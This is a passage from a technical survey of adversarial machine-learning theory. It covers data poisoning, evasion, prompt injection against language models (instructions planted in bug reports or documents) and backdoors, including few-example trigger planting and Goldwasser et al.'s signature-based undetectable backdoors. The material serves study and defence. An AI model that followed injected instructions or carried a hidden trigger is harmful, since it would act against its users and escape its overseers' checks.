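Measuring the advantage of seeing the sample requires comparing attackers who can make the same kinds of change. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) assign a weight ρ(x, x′) to changing example x into x′, with an infinite weight for forbidden changes. An adaptive attacker sees the sample and may make any changes whose average weight per example is at most 1. An oblivious attacker must choose an altered version D′ of the original distribution D before the sample is drawn, and the same limit applies to the average weight over D. If every change has weight 1/η, the adaptive attacker can replace a share η of the sample, as in nasty noise, and the oblivious attacker can shift up to a share η of the probability in D. Giving infinite weight to any change in the message restricts both attackers to changing labels.

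Blanc and Valiant prove that a learner can remove the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the sample by collecting more data than it needs and training on a random part of it. If an algorithm works with n examples against the oblivious attacker, its output will be almost as good by any test when it draws those n examples at random from a much larger sample corrupted by the adaptive attacker. The attacker still controls the overall mix of messages, but cannot tell which ones will be chosen together for the training set.

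Against a learner that subsamples, an attacker who reads the whole sample can achieve little more than one who only changes the distribution. This partly justifies Papernot and colleagues' description of poisoning as a change from D to D′. Blanc and Valiant conclude that hiding a data set from attackers adds little robustness.

Blanc and Valiant's bound on the size of the larger sample is of order n⁴, multiplied by factors that depend on the precision required and on how many changes the attacker can make to each example. For the spam filter's 370 messages, n⁴ is about 19 billion. The true requirement may be much lower, but they show that some polynomial increase is unavoidable.

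Their example is an estimation problem, which for spam could mean estimating how many templates a spammer uses. If there are a million equally common templates, repeats start to appear after about a thousand messages, and the learner can use their frequency to estimate roughly how many templates there are. An attacker who sees the sample before deleting part of it can remove the repeats, and the learner then needs on the order of a million messages. An oblivious attacker cannot know in advance which messages will repeat.

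Seeing the honest data can also matter when the attacker can only add correctly labelled examples, even though such additions might seem harmless. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) studies an attacker who looks at m honest examples before choosing which others to add.

Adding correctly labelled examples does not weaken the error guarantee for ERM. The correct rule still makes no mistakes on the sample, and any rule that fits all the data also fits the honest part. ERM's expected error therefore stays at or below the order of (d/m)·log(m/d), however many examples the attacker adds. The best learners for honest data remove the logarithm and reach d/m, but Larsen and colleagues show that all the known ones can lose this advantage. Some of them train on several large subsets and take a majority vote, and a handful of added examples can bring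 these back to ERM's rate. With d = 20 and m = 10,000, and ignoring constants, their error rises from 0.2% to 1.2%.

The one-inclusion graph learner does much worse. Its guarantee relies on the symmetry of honest data, where the m training messages and the test message all come from D. Each of the m + 1 messages is equally likely to be the one whose label is missing, and the learner arranges its predictions so that few of these possibilities lead to a mistake. The attacker can break this symmetry by adding m messages, forcing an error of 25% even for a class with a VC dimension of 1. If the attacker has to choose the extra messages without seeing the sample, the learner's error returns to the order of d/m.

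Larsen and colleagues do not know whether some other learner can achieve d/m against an attacker who sees the sample. In all their examples, a simple majority vote among all the rules in the class makes no mistakes. Subsampling does not settle the question, because it needs polynomially more data and the question is about a logarithmic factor.

### Knowing which message to attack

All these attackers prepare one corrupted sample, which has to do its damage across all future mail. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test message beforehand and can prepare a different corrupted sample for each target. The term goes back to Barreno and colleagues' 2006 paper. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, turned it into a model of PAC learning:

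1. A sample S of m examples and a target message x with correct label y come independently from D.
2. The attacker sees S, x and y, and replaces up to ηm of the examples to produce S′.
3. The learner L, which does not know the target, trains on S′.
4. The attack succeeds if the resulting rule mislabels x.

The learner's error is now the probability, over S and the target, that some permitted S′ makes the attack succeed. Gao and colleagues point out that this error is a property of the learner rather than of any single rule, because the attacker may choose a different S′ for each target, which may produce a different rule.

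They proved that any PAC-learnable class remains learnable if the share of examples the attacker can change shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The learner trains on a small random part of the sample, which probably contains none of the attacker's examples. Suppose the attacker can change 10 messages and the filter needs 370 for training. If the operator collects 1,369,000 messages and picks 370 at random, the chance of including any of the 10 is at most 0.27%.

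This defence works only if the attacker cannot predict which messages the learner will pick. Gao and colleagues defend against an attacker who can predict this by dividing the sample into blocks, training a rule on each and taking a vote among the rules' predictions. They also showed that if the attacker can change a fixed share of the sample, PAC learning is impossible for some classes, including linear rules.

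In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues attacked nearest-neighbour classifiers, logistic regression and two types of neural network. Methods that were more accurate without an attack, such as convolutional networks, tended to be more vulnerable. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways of preventing overfitting, did not help. Gao and colleagues suggest that models that in some sense memorise their data may be easier to mislead about a single example.

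*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) shows how much error an attacker who knows the target can force by corrupting a fixed share η of the data. In the realizable case, the best achievable error is of order dη, compared with 2η for a nasty attacker who does not know the target.

The factor d appears because the attacker can spend the whole budget on one kind of message. Suppose the filter with 20 words receives mail in which every message contains exactly one of those words. One word appears in 90.5% of the mail and each of the other 19 in 0.5%, so a sample of 10,000 messages contains each rare word about 50 times. With η = 1%, the attacker can change 100 messages, which is enough to put either label on every message containing the same rare word as the target. A filter that follows those labels will be wrong whenever the target contains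 a rare word, which is 9.5% of the time. A filter that ignores them has to guess, and for some word lists it will be wrong at least half as often, or on about 4.7% of all mail. An attacker with the same budget who did not know the target could reverse the majority label for only about four of the rare words, which gives an error of 2%.

Hanneke and colleagues match this lower bound, up to a constant, with a deterministic learner that also uses blocks and a vote. It divides the sample into about 7ηm blocks, so the attacker can corrupt at most about one block in seven. The vote can then misclassify a message only if more than a third of the blocks contain no corrupted data and still produce rules that misclassify it.

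For example, with η = 0.01% and a million messages, the attacker can spoil 100 of 700 blocks. Each block has about 1,429 messages, and a good learner with d = 20 trained on that much honest data has an expected error of about 1.4%. The chance that 250 or more of the 700 rules would be wrong about the target without an attack is therefore at most 3.9%. This upper bound is about twenty times dη, whereas the lower bound is dη/32. Hanneke and colleagues leave the exact constant open.

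### When no rule is perfect

In the agnostic setting, a deterministic learner can do far worse. Suppose all the filter's messages have the same features, perhaps because they contain none of the 20 words, and a share p of them is spam. The best rule gives every message the more common label and is wrong with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller.

Suppose p is one half and the filter follows the majority of 10,000 training labels. The number of "spam" labels has a standard deviation of 50, so an attacker who knows the target's label can almost always make the majority disagree with that label by changing 150 training labels, or 1.5% of the sample. The filter is then wrong about 99.9% of the time, while the best rule is wrong only half the time.

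Moving the threshold away from one half does not help. A deterministic learner that works at all must answer "honest" when p is close to 0 and "spam" when it is close to 1. For some p in between, it gives each answer on about half of all samples. A theorem by Michel Talagrand implies that not many more than √m changes are then enough to reverse the answer on almost any sample. An attacker who can choose p can therefore force an error close to 1 by changing a share of the sample that shrinks towards zero as m grows.

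Hanneke and colleagues state the result in a weaker form, that the error is at least twice the best rule's. They also give a deterministic learner whose error is at most a constant multiple of the best rule's error plus a term of order dη. Because the constant is at least 2, this bound is trivial when the best rule is wrong half the time.

Random sampling prevents this collapse. Suppose that the filter waits until the attacker has finished, then draws 67 of the 10,000 labels at random and follows their majority. On average, the attacker has changed one of the 67. The attack lowers the share of labels that match the target's from about 50% to 48.5%, which is enough to decide the majority of all 10,000 but has little effect on the majority of 67. The filter is now wrong about 60% of the time instead of 99.9%. The smaller sample is still reliable when the answer is clear. If 90% of all the labels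 match the target's, most of a random 67 almost certainly will too.

*Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that randomised learners can keep their error within about √(dη) of the best rule's, and that no learner can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, d = 1 and η = 1.5%, so √(dη) is about 12 percentage points. The filter's error was about 10 percentage points above the minimum.

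The lower bound follows from how the learner's answers change with p. To be accurate without an attack, the learner has to go from almost always answering "honest" to almost always answering "spam" as p rises from ½ − √η to ½ + √η. Somewhere in that range, its probability of answering "spam" must rise by an amount of order √η while p rises by only 2η. The attacker sets p in the middle of that 2η interval, and can then make the sample look as if p were η higher or lower, depending on which wrong answer they want.

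For richer classes, a random subsample is not enough, because many learners are easily thrown off by a few changed examples. Chornomaz and colleagues instead have the learner pick a rule at random, with a probability proportional to e^(−t × empirical risk). Researchers in differential privacy use the same device, since they also need outputs that barely change when a few records do. For the million word lists and η = 0.01%, they would set t to about 372. The attacker can then change the weight of any list by at most 4%, while a list with an empirical risk one percentage point higher is about 41 times less likely to be picked. (If the class is infinite, the learner first uses a small part of the sample to select a finite set of representative rules.)

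The filter that draws 67 labels has to keep its random choices private, because an attacker who knew which labels it would draw could change exactly those. But Chornomaz and colleagues show how to convert any learner with private randomness into one that does just as well when the attacker sees its random bits. The new learner draws a number r between 0 and 1, and answers "spam" if the original learner would have done so with probability at least r. If the target is spam and the attacker can lower that probability from 50% to 40%, seeing r helps the attacker only when r is between 0.4 and 0.5. For any fixed r, some value of p would make this learner as fragile as a deterministic one, but p is set before the learner draws r.

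### Targeted poisoning and the specificity axis

Specificity made no difference to the Kearns–Li theorem, but the results on instance-targeted poisoning show that it can make a large difference if the attacker knows the target before corrupting the data. An attacker who wants to block one message but finds out which one only after training gains nothing from being specific. Hanneke and colleagues also mention an intermediate case, subpopulation attacks, in which the attacker knows only which group the test message will come from.

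The focused attack on SpamBayes is close to the formal model because Nelson and colleagues picked their targets at random from honest mail. However, their attacker could only add messages and had to guess the target's words. Real attackers choose their own targets, but the guarantees, like those of ordinary PAC learning, are averages over messages drawn from D. The error under targeted poisoning can therefore be low even if the attack succeeds on the message a spammer chooses.

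## Changed inputs at test time

An attacker who cannot change the training data can still choose the messages that the trained filter classifies. Papernot and colleagues described this as a change from the distribution D to some D′, which does not specify how the attacker can alter a given message. Most later theory specifies which altered versions of each message the attacker can use.

### Robust risk

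The perturbation set U(x) contains every input that the attacker may submit in place of x. If a spammer can misspell one word, U(x) contains x itself and every message that results from deleting one candidate word from x. For photographs, researchers often let U(x) contain every image in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small amount. The robust risk of a rule h is

R_U(h) = Pr[h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)], with (x, y) drawn from D.

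If U(x) contains only x, robust risk equals ordinary risk. Otherwise, it is still an average over messages, but each message is judged under its worst permitted disguise. Suppose the correct list has zero ordinary risk, but 10% of all mail is spam that contains exactly one listed word. The list's robust risk against a spammer who can delete one word is then 10%.

Robust risk also captures the failure that α-effectiveness missed. The list without "casino" had a risk of only 0.2%. But if spammers can reword any of their messages so that "casino" is the only word left from the full list, the shorter list's robust risk is the entire share of mail that is spam. The full list still catches the reworded messages.

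### Three meanings of a successful evasion

The formula compares the filter's answer on the altered message with the label of the original. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different comparisons in the literature. If the attacker changes x into x′, the attack succeeds when

- h(x′) ≠ h(x), under the prediction-change definition;
- h(x′) ≠ c(x), under the corrupted-instance definition;
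- h(x′) ≠ c(x′), under the error-region definition.

Suppose the correct list contains "lottery" and "pills", but the filter has learned only "lottery". The attacker can add or delete one word.

| Original message | Altered message | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | "lottery", "pills" | Success | Failure | Failure |
| "lottery" | neither word | Success | Success | Failure |
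| neither word | "pills" | Failure | Failure | Success |
| "lottery", "pills" | "pills" | Success | Success | Success |

In the first row, the attacker has only corrected the filter's mistake. The second row is harder to judge because it depends on what the spammer changed. If the spammer disguised the word "lottery", the message is still an advertisement and should keep its label, as the corrupted-instance definition assumes. If the spammer removed the offer itself, the filter has no reason to block the message, and the error-region definition gives the sensible answer.

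The corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree whenever no permitted change alters the correct label. The prediction-change definition agrees with them if the filter also labelled the original correctly. Diochnos and his co-authors accept that both conditions can hold for images that look the same to a person, but prefer the error-region definition in general. A perfect rule has no adversarial risk under that definition but may have a great deal under the other two.

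The choice can considerably change how many words an attacker has to delete. Suppose each of the 20 words occurs independently with probability one half, and the correct list has 12 words. A sample of 370 messages then has a 91% chance of containing no honest mail, in which case the elimination algorithm keeps all 20 words. An attacker has to delete ten words on average to change this filter's answer, but only six to reach the error region. This is because a message with none of the 12 correct words is honest, and the filter still blocks it for one of the other eight.

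Diochnos and colleagues also proved a limit on the robustness of every classifier under this distribution, using the error-region definition. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs with n yes-or-no entries, changing about 1.17√n entries is enough to move half of all inputs into its error region. For n = 10,000, that is 117 entries. This holds because even the most compact set containing 1% of the inputs has half of all inputs within that distance. They acknowledge that their proof does not cover the distributions that produce images or speech.

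### Learning when U is known

In robust PAC learning, the learner receives a clean sample, knows U, and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, output a rule whose robust risk is within ε of the lowest in H. Most of this theory uses the corrupted-instance definition. The natural method is robust ERM, which picks the rule in H that misclassifies the fewest training messages when an attacker may change each one in any way U allows.

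For a finite class, the counting argument for ordinary learning also works when robust risk replaces risk, so 370 messages are still enough for the million word lists. But the argument requires at least one list to classify every message correctly in every disguise, which is a much stronger assumption than in ordinary learning.

Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, extended the theory to infinite classes. They replace each rule h with a corrupted rule. It gives h's answer on x if h answers the same way throughout U(x), and otherwise gives a special answer that always counts as wrong. The ordinary risk of the corrupted rule equals the robust risk of h. The adversarial VC dimension, d_U, is the size of the largest set of labelled examples on which the corrupted rules can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers. Robust ERM then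 succeeds with a number of examples of order

(d_U·log(d_U/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε².

A halfspace compares a weighted total of n measurements with a threshold, as the weighted spam filter does. If the attacker's changes are bounded, d_U for halfspaces is n + 1, the same as the ordinary VC dimension. A halfspace withstands an attack on x if x lies far enough on the correct side of the threshold. With suitable scaling, the distance from the threshold is a linear function of the weights, so requiring this margin does not let the class produce more patterns. If the attacker can change one measurement without limit, d_U falls by one, because no robust rule can use that measurement.

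For other classes, the adversarial VC dimension can be much larger than the ordinary one. One example is the class of rules on an n-dimensional grid that each flag exactly one point. No rule flags two points, so d = 1. If the attacker can move every coordinate by up to one step, a rule fails on every honest point that can reach its flagged point. Cullina and colleagues found n honest points such that, for any subset of them, some rule fails on exactly that subset. The adversarial VC dimension is therefore at least n.

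### Why a proper learner can fail

A large d_U makes the bound for robust ERM useless but does not prove that learning is impossible. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that some classes with d = 1 cannot be robustly learned by any proper learner, but an improper learner can robustly learn any class with finite d under any U.

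The counterexample can be illustrated with 300 honest messages whose perturbation sets do not overlap. Every rule in the class accepts all 300, but each rule wrongly flags disguised versions, called traps, of exactly 100 of them. There is one rule for every choice of 100 messages, and no two rules share a trap. The VC dimension is at most 1, because if one rule flags two inputs, no other rule flags either of them.

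Suppose the mail consists of 200 of these messages, all equally common. The only perfect rule has all its traps near the 100 unused messages. The learner sees 100 examples, which show nothing about traps except that those messages are in use. It must return a rule with 100 traps, and can keep them away from the messages it has seen. But at least half of the remaining messages are in use, and it cannot tell which. On average, at least 50 traps will be near messages in use, so the robust risk is at least 25%.

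A larger sample would solve this problem, but the same construction works for any sample size m if there are 3m messages. Montasser and colleagues combined the constructions for all m into a single class, still with d = 1, for which no sample is large enough.

An improper learner can easily avoid this problem by outputting a predictor outside the class. In the example with 300 messages, a majority vote among any three different rules is such a predictor. It is perfectly robust because no two rules share a trap, so the vote flags nothing.

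Montasser and colleagues turned voting into a general method. Their learner runs robust ERM on many small subsets of the sample, then combines the resulting rules by boosting, aiming for a vote that is right about every disguise of every training message. Boosting repeatedly increases the weight of the inputs that the chosen rules get wrong. Even if U(x) is infinite, a finite collection of rules can distinguish only finitely many kinds of disguise, so the learner needs to check only one of each kind. Boosting continues until at least five ninths of the rules are right about each disguise checked. The learner then removes rules from the vote until a small number of training examples determines it. Because so few examples determine the vote, it is unlikely to fit all the others by luck.

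### The price in examples

The number of votes left after thinning depends on the dual VC dimension, d*, which reverses the roles of rules and messages. It is the size of the largest set of rules for which every possible combination of answers occurs on some message. The 2019 learner needed on the order of d·d*/ε examples, apart from logarithmic factors. For the word lists d* is 20, the same as d, but for some classes it is 2^(d+1) − 1, which made the bound exponential in d. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (2025) still described the known bounds as exponential. It studied an easier problem, in which the learner is compared only with the best rule under a somewhat larger U.

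Two papers removed the exponential dependence in 2026. In August, Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved that order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples are enough in the realizable case. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, independently reached the same bound by a different method, and also proved that order (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough in the agnostic case. Both bounds match those for ordinary PAC learning, so in the worst case over D and U, robustness multiplies the number of examples by at most a constant.

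Both methods are forms of bagging, an old technique in which a learner trains many rules on random parts of its data and takes their majority vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner tosses a coin for each training message to decide whether to keep it, runs robust ERM on the kept messages, and takes the majority vote of the resulting rules over all possible outcomes of the tosses.

The proof for the realizable case concerns how often the vote fails on a message when that message is left out of training. Suppose this happens for q of the m messages, and choose one disguise that fools the vote for each. At least half of the rules trained without a given message are wrong about its disguise, but every rule trained with it is right. Therefore, at least 1/16 of all the rules are wrong about at least q/5 of the disguises.

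A rule can be wrong about a particular group of q/5 disguises only if the coin tosses left out all the corresponding messages, which has probability 2^(−q/5). When q exceeds d, rules from a class with VC dimension d can produce at most about (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on q inputs, where e ≈ 2.718. These are too few to account for one rule in sixteen unless q is at most 60d. A fresh message is in the same position as one left out of training, so the expected robust risk is at most about 60d/m.

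Because its constant is large, this formula requires 24,000 messages to bring the expected robust risk for the word lists down to 5%, whereas the counting argument needed 370 for a stronger guarantee. The new result is useful for infinite classes, where the counting argument does not apply.

Robust learning still takes more computation than ordinary PAC learning. Training a rule on every subset of the sample is infeasible, but a random selection of subsets is enough, and the number of rules needed is of order d*. Montasser proved that some classes require this many. For these classes, d* is 2^(d+1) − 1. Any learner that can use the class only through robust ERM, and runs it fewer than d* times, has a robust risk above 20% with probability at least one third, however much training data it has. In ordinary PAC learning, a vote among three runs of ERM is enough.

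Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. For example, if U(x) is the entire input space, the attacker can turn any message into any other, and the only useful rules are to flag everything or to flag nothing. If one of these rules is perfect, one example is enough to identify it, even if H contains every possible rule. But if half of all mail is spam, the best robust risk is 50%, and a learner that reaches it still satisfies the definition of robust learning. The 2026 bounds guarantee a robust risk close to that of the best rule in H, which may itself be high.

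### When the attacker aims for the error region

Robust learning needs far more examples under the error-region definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, showed that learning halfspaces robustly can take a number of examples exponential in the number of measurements n, even when D is a standard Gaussian distribution. A learner with m examples will probably be unable to distinguish two rules that differ on about one input in 100m, so it may choose the wrong one and have an error region of roughly that size. In a high-dimensional Gaussian distribution, almost every input lies close to such a region. To withstand changes of up to a small share ρ of an input's typical length, the learner needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as 2^(kρ²n), for some constant k.

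Simple word lists have the same difficulty. Suppose there are 40 candidate words, each present with probability one half, and two possible lists of 12 words with none in common. Almost every message contains words from both lists, so both lists flag it. There is an 83% chance that no message in a sample of 370 distinguishes the two lists. If the learner picks the wrong list, an attacker who can delete six words from each message can make the lists disagree on about 85% of all messages.

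About one message in 2,000 distinguishes these lists, and each word added to both halves that fraction. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) uses this idea, stated in terms of equivalent AND rules, to show that no learner can learn robustly from a polynomial number of examples once the attacker's budget grows faster than the logarithm of n. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) strengthens the result by proving that the number of examples must grow exponentially with the budget.

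These results do not contradict the 2026 bounds, because the same filter can have very different risks under the two definitions. Suppose the correct list has 12 of the 40 words but the filter flags a message if it contains any of the 40. If altered messages keep their original labels, an attacker limited to six changes can defeat the filter on about 0.02% of mail. If the label depends on the altered text, the attacker can turn 61% of mail into honest messages that the filter blocks. Only the first figure matters to a spammer trying to get advertisements delivered.

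### Too few examples, too much computation, or the wrong U

A puzzle about image classifiers prompted much of this theory. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) reported that the best defence known at the time classified fewer than half of a standard set of small images correctly under tiny changes, while ordinary accuracy on the same images was above 95%. The paper lists four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has yet found the right algorithm. It takes human vision as evidence against the first.

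If the problem is too few examples, robust error on new inputs should fall as the training set grows. Some evidence fits this. Montasser notes that networks trained against attacks often have low robust error on their training data but high robust error on new data. Bubeck and his co-authors discuss a task with two Gaussian clusters of data, where one example is enough for ordinary learning but robust learning needs at least on the order of √n. They regard this as a modest increase, and show that if one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a number of examples proportional to log N is enough to find a good one.

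The 2026 bounds further weaken this explanation for learners that can use voting, but not for a single network trained by robust ERM. They also suggest an experiment, which Hanneke and Shaeiri did not run. If researchers have been using the wrong kind of algorithm, voting among independently trained robust networks should narrow the gap.

If computation is the obstacle, more data will not help any fast algorithm find a robust rule, even though an exhaustive search would find one from a small sample. Bubeck et al. constructed a task with this property. A computer can quickly find a simple linear rule that classifies ordinary inputs well. A polynomial number of examples is enough to identify a robust rule, but that rule depends on a hidden subspace, where the data look like Gaussian noise in many statistical respects. Any algorithm that works only with statistical averages, as most learning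 algorithms do, needs exponentially many averages to find the robust rule.

*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) replaces the restriction to averages with a standard cryptographic assumption, so its result covers all efficient algorithms. It also makes the hidden rule robust to changes about as large as the inputs. Both tasks are artificial, so the results prove that computation can be the obstacle, but not that it is the obstacle for photographs or email.

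If U is too small, a filter will do well on new messages under every disguise its designers listed, but attackers will still get through with others. For example, a filter that withstands any single misspelling has no guarantee against two, or against an advertisement sent as a picture. More data or computing power won't help, because the filter already handles the disguises in U.

If U is too large, it contains altered inputs whose correct label has changed. Under the corrupted-instance definition, a perfectly accurate rule has a high robust risk on such a U, so accuracy and robustness appear to conflict. An operator can check for this by showing people the altered messages and asking whether they would still call them spam.

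### Prompt injection

For language models, U is hard to write down. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes how a program usually joins a trusted prompt to outside data and gives the model the result as one string. The prompt might ask the model to fix a bug, and the data might be a bug report in which an attacker has planted instructions.

Some of the PAC description still applies. Let x be a prompt together with a document, and let U(x) contain the same prompt with every document the attacker could supply. The attacker acts on a finished system without changing its training data. An operator could also reasonably want an average over tasks and a worst case over documents. Instead of using correct labels, the operator can list forbidden actions for each prompt, such as sending a file to a stranger. Robust risk is then the probability that, for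 a task drawn from D, some document causes a forbidden action.

However, a system that never does anything is perfect by this measure. Judging whether the system is also useful requires a correct output for each altered input, and all three definitions have problems here. A different bug report calls for a different fix, so a changed output doesn't show that an attack succeeded, and the correct output for the original report may be wrong for the altered one. The error-region definition uses the correct output for the altered report, but somebody has to decide what that is when the report contains instructions.

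*Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) distinguishes three things a model can do with an injected instruction: execute it, process it as part of the data, or ignore it. If an attacker adds a sentence phrased as a command to a document that the model has to translate, a faithful translation includes that sentence. A model that silently drops it still translates the original document correctly, so the corrupted-instance definition counts this as a success for the defender, even though the translation omits part of the text the model was given. Benchmarks that record only whether the model obeyed the command do not distinguish between translating the sentence and dropping it.

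Many systems would be less useful if they treated all outside text as data, though this rule would settle what the correct output is. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that a model acting on a user's behalf may need to learn from a web page how to operate a service, which means following some instructions it finds there. The paper lists a precise definition of the separation between instructions and data as an open problem. It adds that separation alone would probably not be enough, because false data can lead a system to act harmfully even if it follows no outside instructions.

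*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention of attacks is impossible in models that convert instructions and data into the same kind of internal representation, with no enforced barrier between them. Such a model cannot reliably determine where text came from, and outside text enters the computations that control the model's behaviour. Finite training also cannot guarantee that the model treats every wording of the same content alike.

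PAC learning can cope with infinitely many disguises, but only by tolerating an error of ε and comparing the learner with the best rule in H. The theorem shows that the error cannot be zero, but not how small it could be. Its first two parts concern the model's design, so in PAC terms they are limits on H that no amount of training data can remove. The paper therefore recommends an architecture with separate channels for instructions and data, which amounts to choosing a different H.

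## Backdoors and other attacks that span training and use

A spammer who uses a backdoor acts during both training and use. They first plant training examples that teach the filter to accept any message containing an odd string, say "qzx". Months later, they add "qzx" to their advertisements. Neither step does harm alone, because the poisoned filter works normally on mail without "qzx", and the string has no effect on a filter trained without the planted examples.

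Classifying attacks by stage means analysing the two steps separately, which tends to miss the damage. The theory of poisoning measures risk on honest mail from D, and that risk hardly changes. The theory of evasion assumes honest training, after which the attacker must search for a disguise that works, but this attacker chose the disguise beforehand. Suppose half of all mail is spam, the poisoned filter is wrong on 2% of ordinary mail, and U(x) contains x and a copy of x with "qzx" added. The filter's risk is 2%, but its robust risk is at least 50%.

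If "qzx" occurs in one ordinary message in ten million, a test of the filter on 10,000 fresh messages has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

### Poisoning that prepares an evasion

Diochnos and colleagues defined hybrid attacks in their 2019 paper on how many examples robust learning can require. In these attacks, a poisoner alters the training sample and tells an evader what they know. The evader then sees the learned rule h and alters test inputs.

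Suppose a filter checks 10,000 candidate words, each of which occurs in a message independently with probability one half. One possible list has nine words, and another has the same nine plus "casino". The two lists disagree only about messages that contain "casino" and none of the nine, which make up one message in 1,024. The poisoner deletes those messages, about 0.1% of the training data, so the learner cannot tell which list is correct, however much mail it collects. If it picks the wrong one, the evader can raise the risk to 100%, because at most ten changes move any message into the error region. The evader deletes whichever of the nine words the message contains and adds "casino" if it is missing.

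Without the poisoner, a sample of 10,000 messages would contain about ten that settle the question. The hybrid attack differs in this way from evasion alone, where a large enough sample helps.

The general theorem needs several conditions:

- H contains the correct rule, and D is one fixed distribution, so the result does not depend on an unusual choice of D.
- The inputs are concentrated, meaning that any set with half of the probability grows to cover almost all of it when the attacker may make somewhat more than √n changes. Independent yes-or-no entries have this property, and so do Gaussian measurements.
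- H contains pairs of rules that disagree on a share of inputs close to any chosen size, down to exponentially small ones.
- The poisoner may remove a share λ of the examples. λ can shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/n, for example 1/n¹⁰.
- The evader's budget is of order √(n·ln(1/λ)), which is √n apart from a logarithmic factor.
- The attack succeeds if the altered input lies in the error region.

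Under these conditions, no learner can guarantee even an error of at most 90% with a failure chance of at most 49%, whatever the sample size. The poisoner hides a region of probability about λ where two rules disagree. For at least one of the rules, the learner is wrong on at least half of that region. Because of concentration, the evader can then reach this small error region from 99% of all inputs. Randomised predictors do slightly better but still cannot guarantee an error of at most 49%.

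The Kearns–Li attacker needed a constant share of the data because poisoning alone had to produce all the error. The hybrid poisoner only has to produce an error of order λ, which the evader then magnifies, but it has to know D and delete other people's messages, which few spammers can do. Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds when altered messages keep their original labels. They liken hybrid attacks to planted triggers, but their evader changes each message differently instead of adding the same trigger to all of them.

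### Room for a trigger

Manoj and Blum (2021) asked in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* when an attacker can plant a trigger through the data alone. Their attacker draws random messages with one label, adds the trigger, gives them the other label and puts them in the training set. The trigger must not change a message's correct label. The learner uses ERM, and H contains a rule that classifies all ordinary mail correctly. The attack must work no matter how many clean messages the learner collects.

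Manoj and Blum define the memorization capacity of H as the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs that H can label in every possible way while still agreeing with the correct rule on ordinary mail. It is at most the VC dimension d. A backdoor attack exists if and only if H can memorise at least one set of triggered messages.

With word lists, this depends heavily on the attacker's aim. Adding a word to a message never makes a list stop flagging it, so no added trigger can get spam through. But if "qzx" is one of the 20 candidate words and never occurs in ordinary mail, putting it on the list leaves ordinary mail unaffected and blocks every honest message that contains it. An attacker who can insert "qzx" into a competitor's newsletters can therefore block them. A filter that gives each word a weight is open to both attacks, because it can also give "qzx" a negative weight large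 enough to cancel out every sign of spam.

ERM can find a list that makes no mistakes on either the clean or the poisoned messages, so the counting argument that gave 370 for honest learning also applies to the poison. With probability 99%, 370 poisoned messages make the backdoor work at least 95% of the time. This number does not depend on how many clean messages there are, so the attack still works with a million of them, when the poison makes up 0.037% of the data. An attacker who can write messages freely needs only one poisoned message, containing "qzx" and no other candidate word, because a list can flag that message only by including "qzx".

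Linear rules on d measurements have spare capacity when ordinary data spans only s of the d directions. The attacker can then plant at least d − s triggers at once. If d is large enough compared with s, a randomly chosen direction will usually work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what ordinary data looks like. If ordinary data fills the whole input space, linear rules have no spare capacity, but more flexible rules may still have some because they can make exceptions for isolated points.

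Papernot and colleagues recommended richer classes of rules as a remedy for altered distributions. Such classes require more data, and Manoj and Blum's result shows that they can also help an attacker, who can use any flexibility not needed to classify ordinary mail.

### When the attacker runs the training

A contractor who trains the filter has more power than someone who can only supply examples. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

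Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. They prove that such backdoors are possible against two kinds of client.

| What the contractor trains | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | A client who can only submit inputs and see the answers | Nobody can efficiently forge a digital signature |
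| A linear rule on random Fourier features | A client who has the complete model, the training data and the random numbers used in training | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard in the worst case |
| A random network with one hidden layer | The same | Finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network is hard on average |

The construction in the first row uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The contractor adds a signature check to the classifier, so that any input with a valid signature gets the contractor's chosen answer. Finding an input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ would amount to forging a signature. A client who has seen triggered inputs still cannot make a new one. Someone able to read the classifier's code might notice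 the check, so the construction hides the backdoor only from clients limited to queries.

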